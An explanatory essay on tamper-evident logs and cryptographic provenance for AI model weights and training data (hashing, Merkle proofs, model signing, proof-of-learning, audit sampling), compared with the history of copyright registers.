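# Tamper-Evident Records of AI Model Weights and Training Data, and What Copyright and Patent Registries Predict About Them

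## What a tamper-evident record can prove

A tamper-evident record of an AI model is an entry in a public list, usually containing a short number that identifies the model's files and a signed statement about where the files came from. "Tamper-evident" means that readers can detect an alteration, but the record can't prevent one. Engineers and policy writers have proposed such records for models and their training data, largely because models now pass between many parties. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists problems that have already occurred on model-sharing sites: malware inside model files, uploads that impersonate well-known organisations, and 1,681 leaked access tokens, any of which might have let a stranger upload a model under somebody else's name.

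Public offices have kept comparable records of copyrights, patents and land for centuries. In introducing the data structures behind these logs, Google (2015) compared internet users' trust in the issuers of website certificates with citizens' trust in land registries. It aimed to let outsiders verify what they had previously taken on trust. The old registries failed in well-documented ways, and whether a log would avoid the same failures depends on what outsiders can verify.

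### Weights, datasets and hashes

A language model consists of code and weights, the numbers it learns in training. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 6.7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each in a file of 13,476,925,163 bytes. A training dataset is also a collection of files, so most of what follows applies to datasets too.

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal digits. For the word "hello" the digits begin 2cf24dba. For "Hello", which differs by a single bit, they begin 185f8db3. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify the 13-gigabyte Llama file. Its hash begins 6234f92a, and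 anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare.

The same sensitivity makes a hash less useful once people adapt a model. People who run models on their own computers often use a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. For example, *Llama 2 7B Chat ggml*, one user's repackaging on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a 4-bit version of 3.79 gigabytes. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), quantization changes the stored numbers while preserving what the model does, so the copy behaves much like the original but has an unrelated hash. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, also changes the weights and therefore the hash. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) makes the general point that a hash fails as a sign of ancestry after any change to the weights. Comparing two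 hashes shows whether two files are identical but not how similar they are, so a copy with one altered bit looks as different from the original as a rival company's model does. To detect related models, researchers have developed lineage tests, which compare the weights or outputs statistically.

### A Merkle tree over four files

A Merkle tree reduces a list of hashes to one hash. Readers can then check that nobody has changed the list by keeping that one hash instead of a full copy of the list. Suppose a developer publishes four files: the weights, the code, the vocabulary file and a list of the training data.

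1. Hash each file, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Join h1 and h2 end to end and hash the result, which gives h12. Do the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash the result, which gives h1234, the tree head.

```
              h1234   (tree head)
             /     \
          h12       h34
         /   \     /   \
       h1    h2  h3    h4
```

If someone now changes one character in the list of training data, h4 changes, which changes h34, which changes h1234. *Verifiable data structures*, a guide from transparency.dev, an open-source project for log software, describes the tree head as a snapshot, in this case of all four files. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, adds a precaution. Before hashing, the operator puts a byte of value 0 in front of an entry and a byte of value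 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An append-only log is a public list, built on a tree of this kind, that only allows entries to be added. The entries are normally short statements containing a hash, because storing 13 gigabytes in a log would be impractical. The operator adds new entries on the right, recomputes the tree head and signs it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that nobody trusts this operator, who must be able to prove that each entry is still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions.

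### Inclusion and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose a reader has file 3 and a signed tree head, and wants to check whether the head covers the file. The operator sends two hashes, h4 and h12. The reader hashes the file to get h3, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, then hashes h12 and h34 together and compares the result with the signed head. If they match, the file is in the log exactly as the reader holds it. To fake a proof for another file, the operator would have to find hashes that produce the same head, which the security of the hash function rules out in practice.

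Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries the log can hold and adds one hash to the proof. With 32-byte hashes, a log with 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A log a thousand times larger needs 30 hashes. Hashing the model file takes far more computation than checking the proof.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Go back to the moment when the log held only the first three files. Its head was then the hash of h12 joined with h3, and a reader saved it. After the fourth file arrives, the operator sends that reader h3, h4 and h12. The reader does two calculations:

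- h12 joined with h3, then hashed, must give the saved head.
- h3 joined with h4, then hashed, gives h34; h12 joined with h34, then hashed, must give the new head.

If both results match, the new log contains the same first three files in the same order, with the fourth after them. If the operator had swapped file 2 in the meantime, h12 would be different and one of the two calculations would fail. Laurie and colleagues give the upper limit for a consistency proof as one hash more than the depth of the tree, or 21 hashes for the log of a million entries. Often fewer are needed. To prove that a seven-file tree extends the four-file tree, the operator needs to send only one hash, which covers the three new entries.

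All this depends on someone having kept the old tree head. An operator who rewrites an entry can recompute every hash above it and sign a valid new tree. An auditor with no record of earlier heads could not detect the change, as transparency.dev warns.

### Split views

A dishonest operator would do better to keep two logs than to rewrite one. Suppose the operator wants to give one company a doctored model without the developer finding out. The operator shows that company a log that includes the doctored model's entry, and shows everyone else a log without it. Each log only adds entries, so every reader receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Engineers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that it defeats the checks in their specification, and that readers must to that extent still treat the log as a trusted third party.

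Readers can expose the deception by comparing signed tree heads. Two heads with the same number of entries but different hashes prove misconduct, and the operator cannot disown them because it signed both. If the two logs differ in length, a reader can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator cannot produce.

Most users will never compare the tree heads they receive with one another, so some logs rely on witnesses, which are independent parties that check each new head against the last one they saw before signing it. The specification *tlog cosignature* gives a short example of the signed document, containing the log's name, the number of entries (20,852,163), the tree head, the operator's signature and a witness's signature. A user's software can require signatures from several witnesses before it accepts an inclusion proof.

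A witness's signature means only that this witness has seen no conflict. A witness who signs for the first time has no earlier head to compare with the new one. And if the company in the example relied on one group of witnesses and the developer on a completely separate one, the operator could show each group a different log. The protection requires enough honest witnesses and some overlap between the groups that different readers trust.

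### Four terms from the registries

Registration is the entry of a claim, such as ownership of a work, in an official register. Some offices examine the claim first, and others accept it without checking. A patent doesn't exist until an office grants it, whereas copyright registration only records a right that generally arises when the author creates the work.

Deposit means giving the registry a copy or sample of the thing claimed, which the registry keeps as evidence of what the claim covered. A hash can only partly replace a deposit, because it can identify the right file if somebody produces it but cannot recover the file if every copy is lost.

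Priority is the legal advantage of having invented, created or filed first, depending on the law. The order of entries in a log bears directly on who filed first, but only indirectly on who invented or created first.

Prima facie evidence is evidence that a court accepts as sufficient unless the other side disproves it. When the law gives a register entry this status, a false entry does harm because the person it wrongs has to refute it. A hash has this status only if a legislature or court grants it.

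### Six questions about a record

People consult a record of a model for different reasons, and it helps to keep these apart:

- Did this file exist by this date?
- Is it unchanged?
- Is it the thing in use?
- Who made it?
- Is the description true?
- Is anything missing from the register?

**Existence by a date.** If outsiders held a tree head on 1 March, and an inclusion proof ties a file to that head, the file existed by 1 March, though it may be years older. The proofs establish only the order of entries. The calendar date comes from whoever kept or countersigned the head at the time.

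**Change since entry.** The reader recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the entry. This check relies almost entirely on mathematics, and it detects a change equally well whether a hacker, a careless website or the developer made it. To answer the other four questions, readers need more than hashes and proofs.

The model people run may differ from the one on record, and quantized copies are the most familiar example. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could start from a model's full-precision weights, repeat the rounding and get the same bytes that people download. Among the 200 most popular Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, 198 contained a suitable file, but none recorded enough about the software environment to meet the test. When Liu and Tsai ran the same rounding on an Apple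 computer and a Linux machine, three of four formats produced different bytes. One compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which changed some close rounding decisions. Changing one compiler setting removed the discrepancy, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. In a further trial on four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor after supplying details missing from the publisher's pages. Publishers could therefore probably fix much of this problem by disclosing more. Logging only the quantized file's hash would not fix it, because a dishonest publisher can log and sign a sabotaged copy just as easily.

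People who use a model over the internet never hold the file. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a ledger entry recording that model X gave a certain answer does not prove that model X ran. Proving that takes special hardware or cryptography that requires a lot of computation.

**Who made it.** Anyone who has downloaded a model can compute its hash and submit it, so an entry alone does not prove who made the model. A digital signature shows only that the signer had the signing key, which may have been stolen. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, only the owner of an identity can tell whether a signature in Sigstore, a log for open-source software, is theirs. The owner, or someone acting for them, therefore has to regularly monitor the log for entries that should not be there.

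**Whether the description is true.** Many proposals would log attestations, which are signed statements about a file or a step in making it, such as "this model was trained on that dataset". A log preserves a statement whether or not it was true when it was entered. "Lies can also be recorded in logs", transparency.dev warns. The 2026 internet standard for logging supply-chain statements, published by the RFC Editor, compares registration to notarization. The service confirms that a submission meets its policy and then records it.

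Some statements in a record are easy to check later. The makers of the USB Armory, a small computer, log the source code and hash of each firmware release, so anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare the hashes. A model can't be reliably checked this way, because repeating its training may not give the same weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a model came about, so outsiders have little to test it against. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) tries to improve on this by having secure hardware produce attestations during training. Its listed threats still include a producer omitting or misstating what went into a model, and it assumes that the service keeping the records is honest.

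An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but no comparable proof covers a model that its developer never submitted. A complete register therefore needs an outside rule that requires developers to submit their models. An ordinary log also cannot prove that a search returned every match, so an operator could leave some out unnoticed. To be sure of finding every entry from one developer, a monitor has to either download and read the whole log or use a verifiable map, a second structure that supports searches readers can check.

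## Technical proposals to log weights and training data

Engineers have proposed keeping records at several points in a model's life, which the table lists in order. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training.

| When | Who makes the record | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Software at the company that runs the computers | Hashes of everything that enters and leaves each processing step, and a description of the machine |
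| During training | The developer | Hashes of the training data in order, the settings and the checkpoints |
| At release | The publisher | A hash of every file, signed under the publisher's name |
| After retirement | The developer | A regular proof that the weights still exist |

Only the release record is commonly used. It is also the easiest to produce, because it leaves out how the model was made.

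### Signing a model with Sigstore

Publishers could already sign their files, but they had to keep a private key safe for years to do it. Sigstore, the log for open-source software, uses keys that the publisher needs for only a few minutes. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it to models. A publisher who uses their software goes through six steps:

1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a list of file names and hashes, called a manifest.
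2. The publisher logs in to an account with a company such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms the publisher's identity to Sigstore.
3. The software creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account.
4. The software signs the manifest with the private key, which the publisher never needs again.
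5. It sends the signature, the certificate and the manifest's hash to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. The publisher uploads a small file containing all this evidence next to the model.

After a user downloads the model, their software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the inclusion proof. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example with Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. The untouched folder passes, but after somebody deletes a configuration file, the software reports a signature mismatch. One signature covers the whole manifest because signing each file separately would let people combine genuine files from different versions into a model that the publisher never released.

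Signing a model takes little computing time. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed the 30-gigabyte repository of Llama 3.1 8B in about 1.5 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The largest model they tried, Llama 3.1 405B at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. Hashing took up nearly all of that time, and it slows sharply when a model no longer fits in the machine's memory. The signing and logging steps took about half a second regardless of model size.

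The log entry adds two protections to the signature. Users can check that they have the same version as everyone else, though a split view remains a risk, and a publisher that monitors the log will notice if a thief signs in its name. Neither helps against an impostor who signs with their own account. Users must give the verification command the identity they expect, and someone who doesn't know which account belongs to Meta can't do that. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that model-sharing sites check signatures themselves and show users a "verified" status, but users would then be relying on the site.

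A model can also be signed without being logged. According to Red Hat, the same software accepts an ordinary private key, a self-signed certificate or a certificate from a company's own certificate authority. In those cases the evidence file contains a public key or certificates but no log entry, so nobody can monitor a log for misuse of the key.

Use of signing in 2026 is uneven. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signed models. NVIDIA uses the format for every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, worked with Google's Kaggle site on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Hugging Face, the dominant site, has more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). It offers an older form of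 signing, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies that found it on fewer than 2% of models. The share of public models with a log entry is probably small, though these figures don't measure it.

Experience with software package sites suggests that a signing requirement would make more difference than better tools. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires signatures. The Python Package Index made them optional, and few people used them. Many of the signatures it received could not be verified, and its maintainers eventually dropped the feature.

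### Atlas and the chain from dataset to model

A signed release tells users nothing about how the publisher made the model. Atlas, the system that Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, is meant to record that. It relies on a program called an attestation client, which runs inside the service that processes the data or trains the model. Suppose a firm cleans a dataset and then fine-tunes a model on it:

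1. The client hashes the raw dataset, monitors the cleaning, hashes the result and signs an attestation, A1, containing both hashes.
2. Before training starts, the client asks a verification service whether the cleaned dataset matches the hash in the log.
3. After training, the client signs a second attestation, A2. It contains the hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished weights, and also the hash of A1.

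If anyone later edits A1, its hash will no longer match the one stored in A2. A person who has the model can therefore trace it back through A2 and A1 to the raw dataset. Spoczynski and colleagues extended Rekor to build an append-only Merkle log that holds all the attestations. The log also stores the expected hash of each file, so a verifier can check the files they receive.

The company running the client could rewrite it to sign false statements. To prevent this, Atlas does the work inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The processor signs a statement of what software it has loaded there. The prototype uses Intel's version, TDX. Users therefore have to trust Intel's hardware instead of the training company's honesty. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities,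 and they exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. They also assume that the verifiers and the log's operator can be trusted.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training, mostly from generating the records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. The 8% figure is a poor guide to the overhead for a frontier model. The two test cases were small: fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and fine-tuning a model that ranks search results. Large training runs also do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), and Spoczynski and colleagues name weak support for attesting GPUs as an obstacle. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but it needs newer hardware to protect computation on the GPU.

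The first entry in the chain is the hash of a dataset that the producer chose and described, and a processor cannot verify that the producer had permission to use the data.

### Individual drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, and anyone may submit a draft to it. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a chain of five signed statements:

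1. The training data: a Merkle tree head covering every document, the number of documents, their licences and the results of any screening for poisoned data.
2. The weights: their hash, and the hash of the first statement.
3. The quantized copy, if there is one: its hash, the hash of the original weights, the rounding error in each layer and the software used.
4. The deployment: which weights a server is running, and the key with which it will sign its answers.
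5. Each answer: the hashes of the question, the answer and the weights, with the time.

A customer with a signed answer could follow the chain back to the training data. In Sharif's sample record for the first statement, the field for whether all the data is licensed is set to "true", but the signature is not evidence that this value is correct.

Liu and Tsai point out weaknesses in the third statement. An outsider can use the hash of the quantization software to identify the program, but not to build an equivalent one on another machine. The draft also doesn't tie the quantized file to the calibration data, which affects how the software rounds the weights. An attacker can also make a few well-chosen changes and stay within the permitted rounding error.

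Sharif also doesn't require anyone to put the statements in a public log, which is a larger omission. Providers publish their signing keys on their own websites. A provider could therefore give a regulator one chain and its customers another, and neither group would have tree heads to compare.

The draft is an individual draft, meaning a personal proposal rather than a standard. Such a proposal usually becomes a standard only after an IETF working group adopts it and the wider organisation approves the result. Drafts lapse after six months at most, and under IETF rules people should cite them only as "work in progress". Sharif's first version, dated 31 March 2026, was due to expire on 2 October. Liu and Tsai, who cite a revision from August, still describe it as an individual draft. Sharif has also posted companion drafts on AI agents' identity, their messages and records of their actions.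 The supply-chain logging standard that the RFC Editor published in 2026 completed the IETF's process, but it is a general framework that doesn't prescribe what a statement about a model should contain.

### Committing to a dataset

A developer may want to answer questions about its training data, such as whether it included a novelist's book, without publishing the data. Sharif's Merkle tree could prove that a document was in the dataset but not that it was absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a structure that can prove either.

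The developer holds a secret key that assigns every possible document to exactly one position in a tree. It fills the positions of the documents it used, leaves the others empty and publishes the tree head. To show a novelist whether it used her book, the developer reveals the book's position and proves both that the key assigns the book there and that the position is full or empty. The novelist learns nothing about the other documents. In a test, building a tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each later proof took tens of microseconds.

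The answer covers only the exact document asked about, so a copy of the novel with one changed comma would count as a different document. More seriously, the developer might have trained on different data from what the tree records. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that their proofs mean little unless somebody can show that the tree matches the data the developer used.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

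A verifier can test a record of training by repeating part of the training. Jia and colleagues (2021) devised this method in *Proof-of-Learning* to show who had trained a model. A thief who copies the finished weights has no record of the intermediate steps. They argued that forging a convincing record would take at least as much work as training the model.

The trainer saves checkpoints and notes which batches of data it used between them. The verifier then chooses a segment, say from checkpoint 7 to checkpoint 8, and does the following:

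- It loads checkpoint 7 and trains on the recorded batches with the recorded settings.
- It compares the resulting weights, W′, with the recorded checkpoint 8, W.
- It accepts the segment if the distance between them, ‖W′ − W‖, is below a threshold ε.

The threshold allows for the slightly different numbers that an honest repetition produces on another machine, but it also leaves some room for cheating. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes the first published attack. The attacker has the finished weights and the training data, and can alter the data. They invent a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, then adjust the training examples until each repeated segment ends close enough to the next invented checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2022) examines records that pass even though they contain steps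 no honest training could produce. Verifiers save effort by repeating only the largest changes in the weights, so an attacker can compute those honestly and fake the rest.

These attacks matter for training data as well as for theft. If a developer can produce a second valid-looking record for the same weights, it can leave a book it used out of that record. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how the two records would then show that the model both was and wasn't trained on the same example.

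Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for regulators. A regulator already knows who trained the model and wants to know whether the developer has handed over the original record. This record, which Shavit calls a training transcript, consists of the settings, the data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for such transcripts. Besides retraining a few segments, a verifier can look for unusual jumps in the model's error or in the size of the weight changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists another test, looking for signs that a checkpoint has memorised the data it had supposedly just seen.

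Shavit suggests that developers commit to the settings and data batches before training starts, so that they can't forge a record to fit the finished weights. An append-only log would suit this well because it can show that the commitment existed by a certain date. The method fits reinforcement learning less easily because the model generates much of its training data as it goes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a further safeguard in which individual chips occasionally save and sign a hash of their memory. A forged record would then have to match those hashes too. The paper rates this safeguard as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development.

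### The objection that nobody can repeat training exactly

In *Crypto x AI*, Allen and colleagues criticise the claim that recording a model's history on a blockchain, a log that many parties run together, makes the model trustworthy. They argue that:

- a record of provenance is not a proof of provenance;
- even exact knowledge of the training data would not settle how a model behaves, because the procedure and the computing environment matter too;
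- most training involves randomness, which makes it infeasible to check the weights against the training process, "even in principle".

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that stores, after each training step, the documents used, the test results and a commitment to the weights. An auditor checks that the hashes link up, that the first and last weights are the expected ones, and that the results agree with the entries. A developer who invented the intermediate entries before logging them could pass all of these checks. The paper acknowledges that the ledger does not prove each step correct.

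The third point is too strong, as work on reproducible training shows. Much of the variation between training runs comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step, rounds it to 1.00, and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and different chips add in different orders.

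In September 2026, a month after the version of the survey that makes this argument, the company Gensyn released a language model that anyone can check step by step. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe how they removed the sources of variation:

- Every sum follows one fixed order on all hardware.
- All machines round in the same way when they multiply two numbers and add a third.
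- All machines treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero.
- Each random number depends only on a starting value and its position in the sequence, and not on which chip computes it.
- The order of the training data doesn't depend on how many machines share the work.

The model has 1.61 billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues published its training data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An ordinary computer with an NVIDIA, Intel-type, ARM or Apple processor can repeat any single step and should get exactly the same bits as the original cluster. This reproducibility makes some core operations several times slower.

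Other groups have made parts of the process repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, though its evidence mainly concerns running models rather than training them. Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. Another team reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped make a reinforcement-learning setup fully reproducible. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) pursues bit-for-bit consistency in reinforcement learning when the work is split differently across machines. It cites NVIDIA's October 2026 guide to repeatable training with Megatron Core, the company's software for large models. Repeatability on one type of machine is weaker than what Donaghy and colleagues achieved, because an outside verifier may not own that type of machine.

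Allen and colleagues are still right about most existing models, because a developer has to build in reproducibility before training starts. Even quantization, which takes far less computation than training, gave different bytes on the two computers that Liu and Tsai compared. Allen and colleagues' second point also holds, because every repeated step will match if a developer openly commits to poisoned data and trains on it correctly.

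### How much a verifier has to repeat

With exact repetition, the threshold ε can be zero, which removes the room for error that earlier attacks used. The verifier still has to decide how many steps to check. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company logs a commitment for every step and regular checkpoints, then seals the whole record. A random draw then decides which steps the auditor will repeat. The draw must come after the record is sealed, because a company that knew the result in advance could do only those steps honestly.

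The chance of catching a cheat follows from simple counting. Suppose a run has N steps, k of them false, and the auditor checks s steps at random. The probability of selecting at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For a run of 200 steps of which the auditor checks 10, the probability is 5% with one false step, 23% with five and 41% with ten. To have a 90% chance of selecting one of five false steps, the auditor would have to check 74 of the 200. With a single false step, it would have to check 180.

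Xia and colleagues tried to reduce this work by using figures the company itself reports, such as the size of each weight change. The auditor checks a group of steps with unusual figures more often, but still draws some steps from the whole run. How well this worked depended on the type of cheating. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each change) but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. On a smaller model, the method cut the median time for a full audit by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate settings. When skipped steps stayed out of the unusual group, the audit took 38% longer than plain random checking. Xia and colleagues also set the number of checks using knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not have. They reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models of 7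 to 14 billion parameters.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to scientific research. A scientist posts a hash covering the checkpoints to a ledger after each pass through the data, and a second scientist repeats a few randomly chosen segments. The check allows a small tolerance because the runs are not exactly repeatable. When a forger reused genuine figures, none of the statistical detectors tested could expose the fabricated run, but repeating segments did. If a fraction f of the segments is fabricated, checking k random segments catches the fabrication with probability of at least 1 − (1 − f)^k. Five checks give 97% if half the run is fabricated, but reaching 90% takes 230 checks if only 1% is. These experiments used networks of at most 500,000 parameters, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly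 because the second scientist trains a model for comparison.

Random checks are therefore good at catching a company that skips much of the work it charged for, but much worse at finding one bad batch. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model of any size, and a developer could fit those into very few training steps. Donaghy and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods and propose that many volunteers each check different steps until they have covered the whole run. The scheme depends on enough people taking part and on somebody tracking which steps remain unchecked.

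An auditor who repeats a training step must also see the data. Xia and colleagues let their auditor inspect the batches and checkpoints, but most commercial developers would refuse to publish either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating the steps in a data centre that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would make such a data centre unnecessary, but in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no practical system for proving the training of a large model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) requires less computation because it proves only how a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof takes 131 seconds to generate and less than half a second to check. It could expose a false claim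 about the model's quality, but it does not show what data the developer used.

### Proving that retired weights still exist

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic or any other developer has deleted a retired model, so advocates of preservation propose that developers regularly prove they still have the files.

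Publishing the file's hash every year would not be enough. The hash never changes, so a developer could keep those 32 bytes and delete everything else. Cryptographers have a better tool, called a proof of retrievability, which asks a different question each time:

1. Before archiving the file, the developer adds some redundant data, so that it can rebuild the file even if a small part goes missing. It then divides the result into blocks and logs a Merkle tree head that covers them.
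2. At each check, a public source of randomness selects some of the blocks.
3. The developer returns those blocks with their inclusion proofs. If the weights are secret, it instead returns a short proof that it has the blocks, which reveals nothing about their contents.
4. Anyone can check the answer against the tree head in the log.

A developer that had lost 1% of the blocks would pass a check of one random block 99% of the time, but a check of 460 random blocks only about 1% of the time. A few terabytes of storage, enough for the Llama 3.1 405B repository, cost a few hundred dollars a year in a commercial data centre, which is little compared with the cost of training.

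A developer could still register a file full of zeros and keep it intact. For a model with public weights, anyone can catch this by comparing the archived file's hash with that of the signed release. For a secret model, an auditor with access to the weights would have to confirm that the archived file is the one the company deployed. The developer could make that easier by logging the hash at launch, when the model is in use and an auditor may be testing it anyway.

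The weights stay with the developer throughout, so the proofs create no extra copy that could be stolen or serve as a backup. A successful check shows that the developer had the file that day, but it doesn't ensure that the file will survive if the company later closes or loses its archive.

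## Copyright registers and unchecked claims

A developer who followed Sharif's draft could declare that all its training data is licensed, and nobody would check this before recording it. Copyright registers have long worked similarly. Officials record who claims to own a work and mostly leave the courts to determine whether the claim is true. Britain ran such a register until 1911. The US register, which is still open, has gained more than 24 million records since 1978.

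### The register at Stationers' Hall

The Stationers' Company, a guild of London booksellers, kept a register of new books from 1557, when it received its royal charter. At first only members could apply to publish a book, and the authorities could refuse a licence if they objected to the contents. *Cancelling Copyrights* (Lauriat and Brauneis, 2026) therefore traces registration to censorship and a publishing oligopoly. The Statute of Anne gave rights to authors in 1710 and required them to register before publication. Parliament seems to have expected trouble from the guild, because the statute also protected books that the clerk might "refuse or neglect to register".

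Many owners never registered. In 1798 a court held in *Beckford v. Hood* that an owner could win damages for an unregistered book. Entries fell from an average of about 620 a year in the five years before the case to about 370 a year in the five years after.

The Copyright Act of 1842 gave owners a stronger reason to register. Copyright still existed without an entry, but nobody could sue an infringer without one. MacGillivray, in *A Treatise Upon the Law of Copyright* (1902), explains the procedure. For five shillings, the owner entered the book's title, its date of first publication, and the names and addresses of the publisher and the owner. The Act then settled what an entry was worth and how to challenge it:

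- A certified copy of an entry was prima facie evidence that the person named in it owned the copyright.
- Anyone who wilfully made a false entry committed a crime.
- Anyone with a real grievance could ask a court to remove or amend an entry. Rival claimants qualified, and so, probably, did a person who wanted to copy a book that had no copyright.

False entries for foreign books were harder to remove. Under an Act of 1844, if somebody published a pirated edition in a country that had a copyright treaty with Britain and then registered it in London, the true author had to win a judgment in that country before a British court would remove the entry.

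Searching the register was a poor way to find out whether a book had copyright. In an 1889 case, the judge remarked that large publishers notoriously registered only when they were about to sue. One claimant registered a few hours before suing, and the court accepted the entry. Courts were much stricter about the details in an entry. One entry failed because it gave the publication date as 23 May 1864 instead of 25 May, and even a clerk's mistake could defeat a claim. The owner could then correct the entry and sue again.

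In 1878, a Royal Commission on copyright recommended moving registration from Stationers' Hall to a government department. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, a bill introduced in July 1879 adopted all of the Commission's recommendations except this one and one other. The Commission also criticised how the copyright statutes were drafted. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Copyright Amendment Act 1842*, quotes its view that their arrangement was often worse than their style, with the 1842 Act as "a conspicuous instance". MacGillivray complained in 1902 that Parliament had still done nothing. The Copyright Act 1911 replaced the 1842 Act and ended compulsory registration.

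### What US examiners check

An examiner at the US Copyright Office usually has the application and a copy of the work. The examiner checks that the work shows some creativity, beyond bare facts, ideas or functional features, and that any names and dates printed on the copy match the application.

Nobody at the Copyright Office checks whether the applicant wrote the work, owns it or copied it. Suppose someone types out another person's unpublished novel, puts their own name on the title page and applies to register it. The text is creative and the names match, so the examiner would approve the application, even if the real author had already registered the same novel. Patent examiners can search earlier inventions, but copyright examiners have no comparable database. Even if they had one, a match wouldn't prove copying, because two people sometimes create similar works independently.

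Refusals are uncommon. Lauriat and Brauneis cite figures from the legal scholar Zvi Rosen, who found that the Office rejected about 2.5% of applications between 1957 and 1977. The rate was about 1% for music and 9% for visual art. The rules also favour approval. An examiner who refuses an application must give written reasons, and the applicant can appeal, but no outsider can appeal against an approval. The Office's policy is to register a work when it is unsure whether a court would find it creative enough.

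The Copyright Office sometimes admits that it could not examine a work. If an applicant deposits a computer program in object code, which people can't read, or blacks out trade secrets, the Office may issue a certificate that carries no presumption of validity. Model weights are at least as hard to read as object code. The operator of a model log could similarly label each statement as checked or unchecked.

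### Stronger certificates and weaker penalties

Over the past century, Congress and the courts have made a registration more valuable and a false one less risky.

| Year | What a registration gained | What happened to penalties for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | The certificate became prima facie evidence of the facts stated in it, and owners had to register before suing | A knowingly false statement could cost the applicant the copyright and a fine of up to $1,000 |
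| 1976 | The certificate also became prima facie evidence that the copyright was valid, and prompt registration gave access to larger awards | Congress abolished the loss of copyright and set the maximum fine at $2,500 |
| 2008 | No major change | An error now defeated a registration only if the applicant knew of it and the Office would have refused the application because of it |
| 2022 | No major change | In *Unicolors v. H&M*, the Supreme Court applied the same protection to mistakes about the law |

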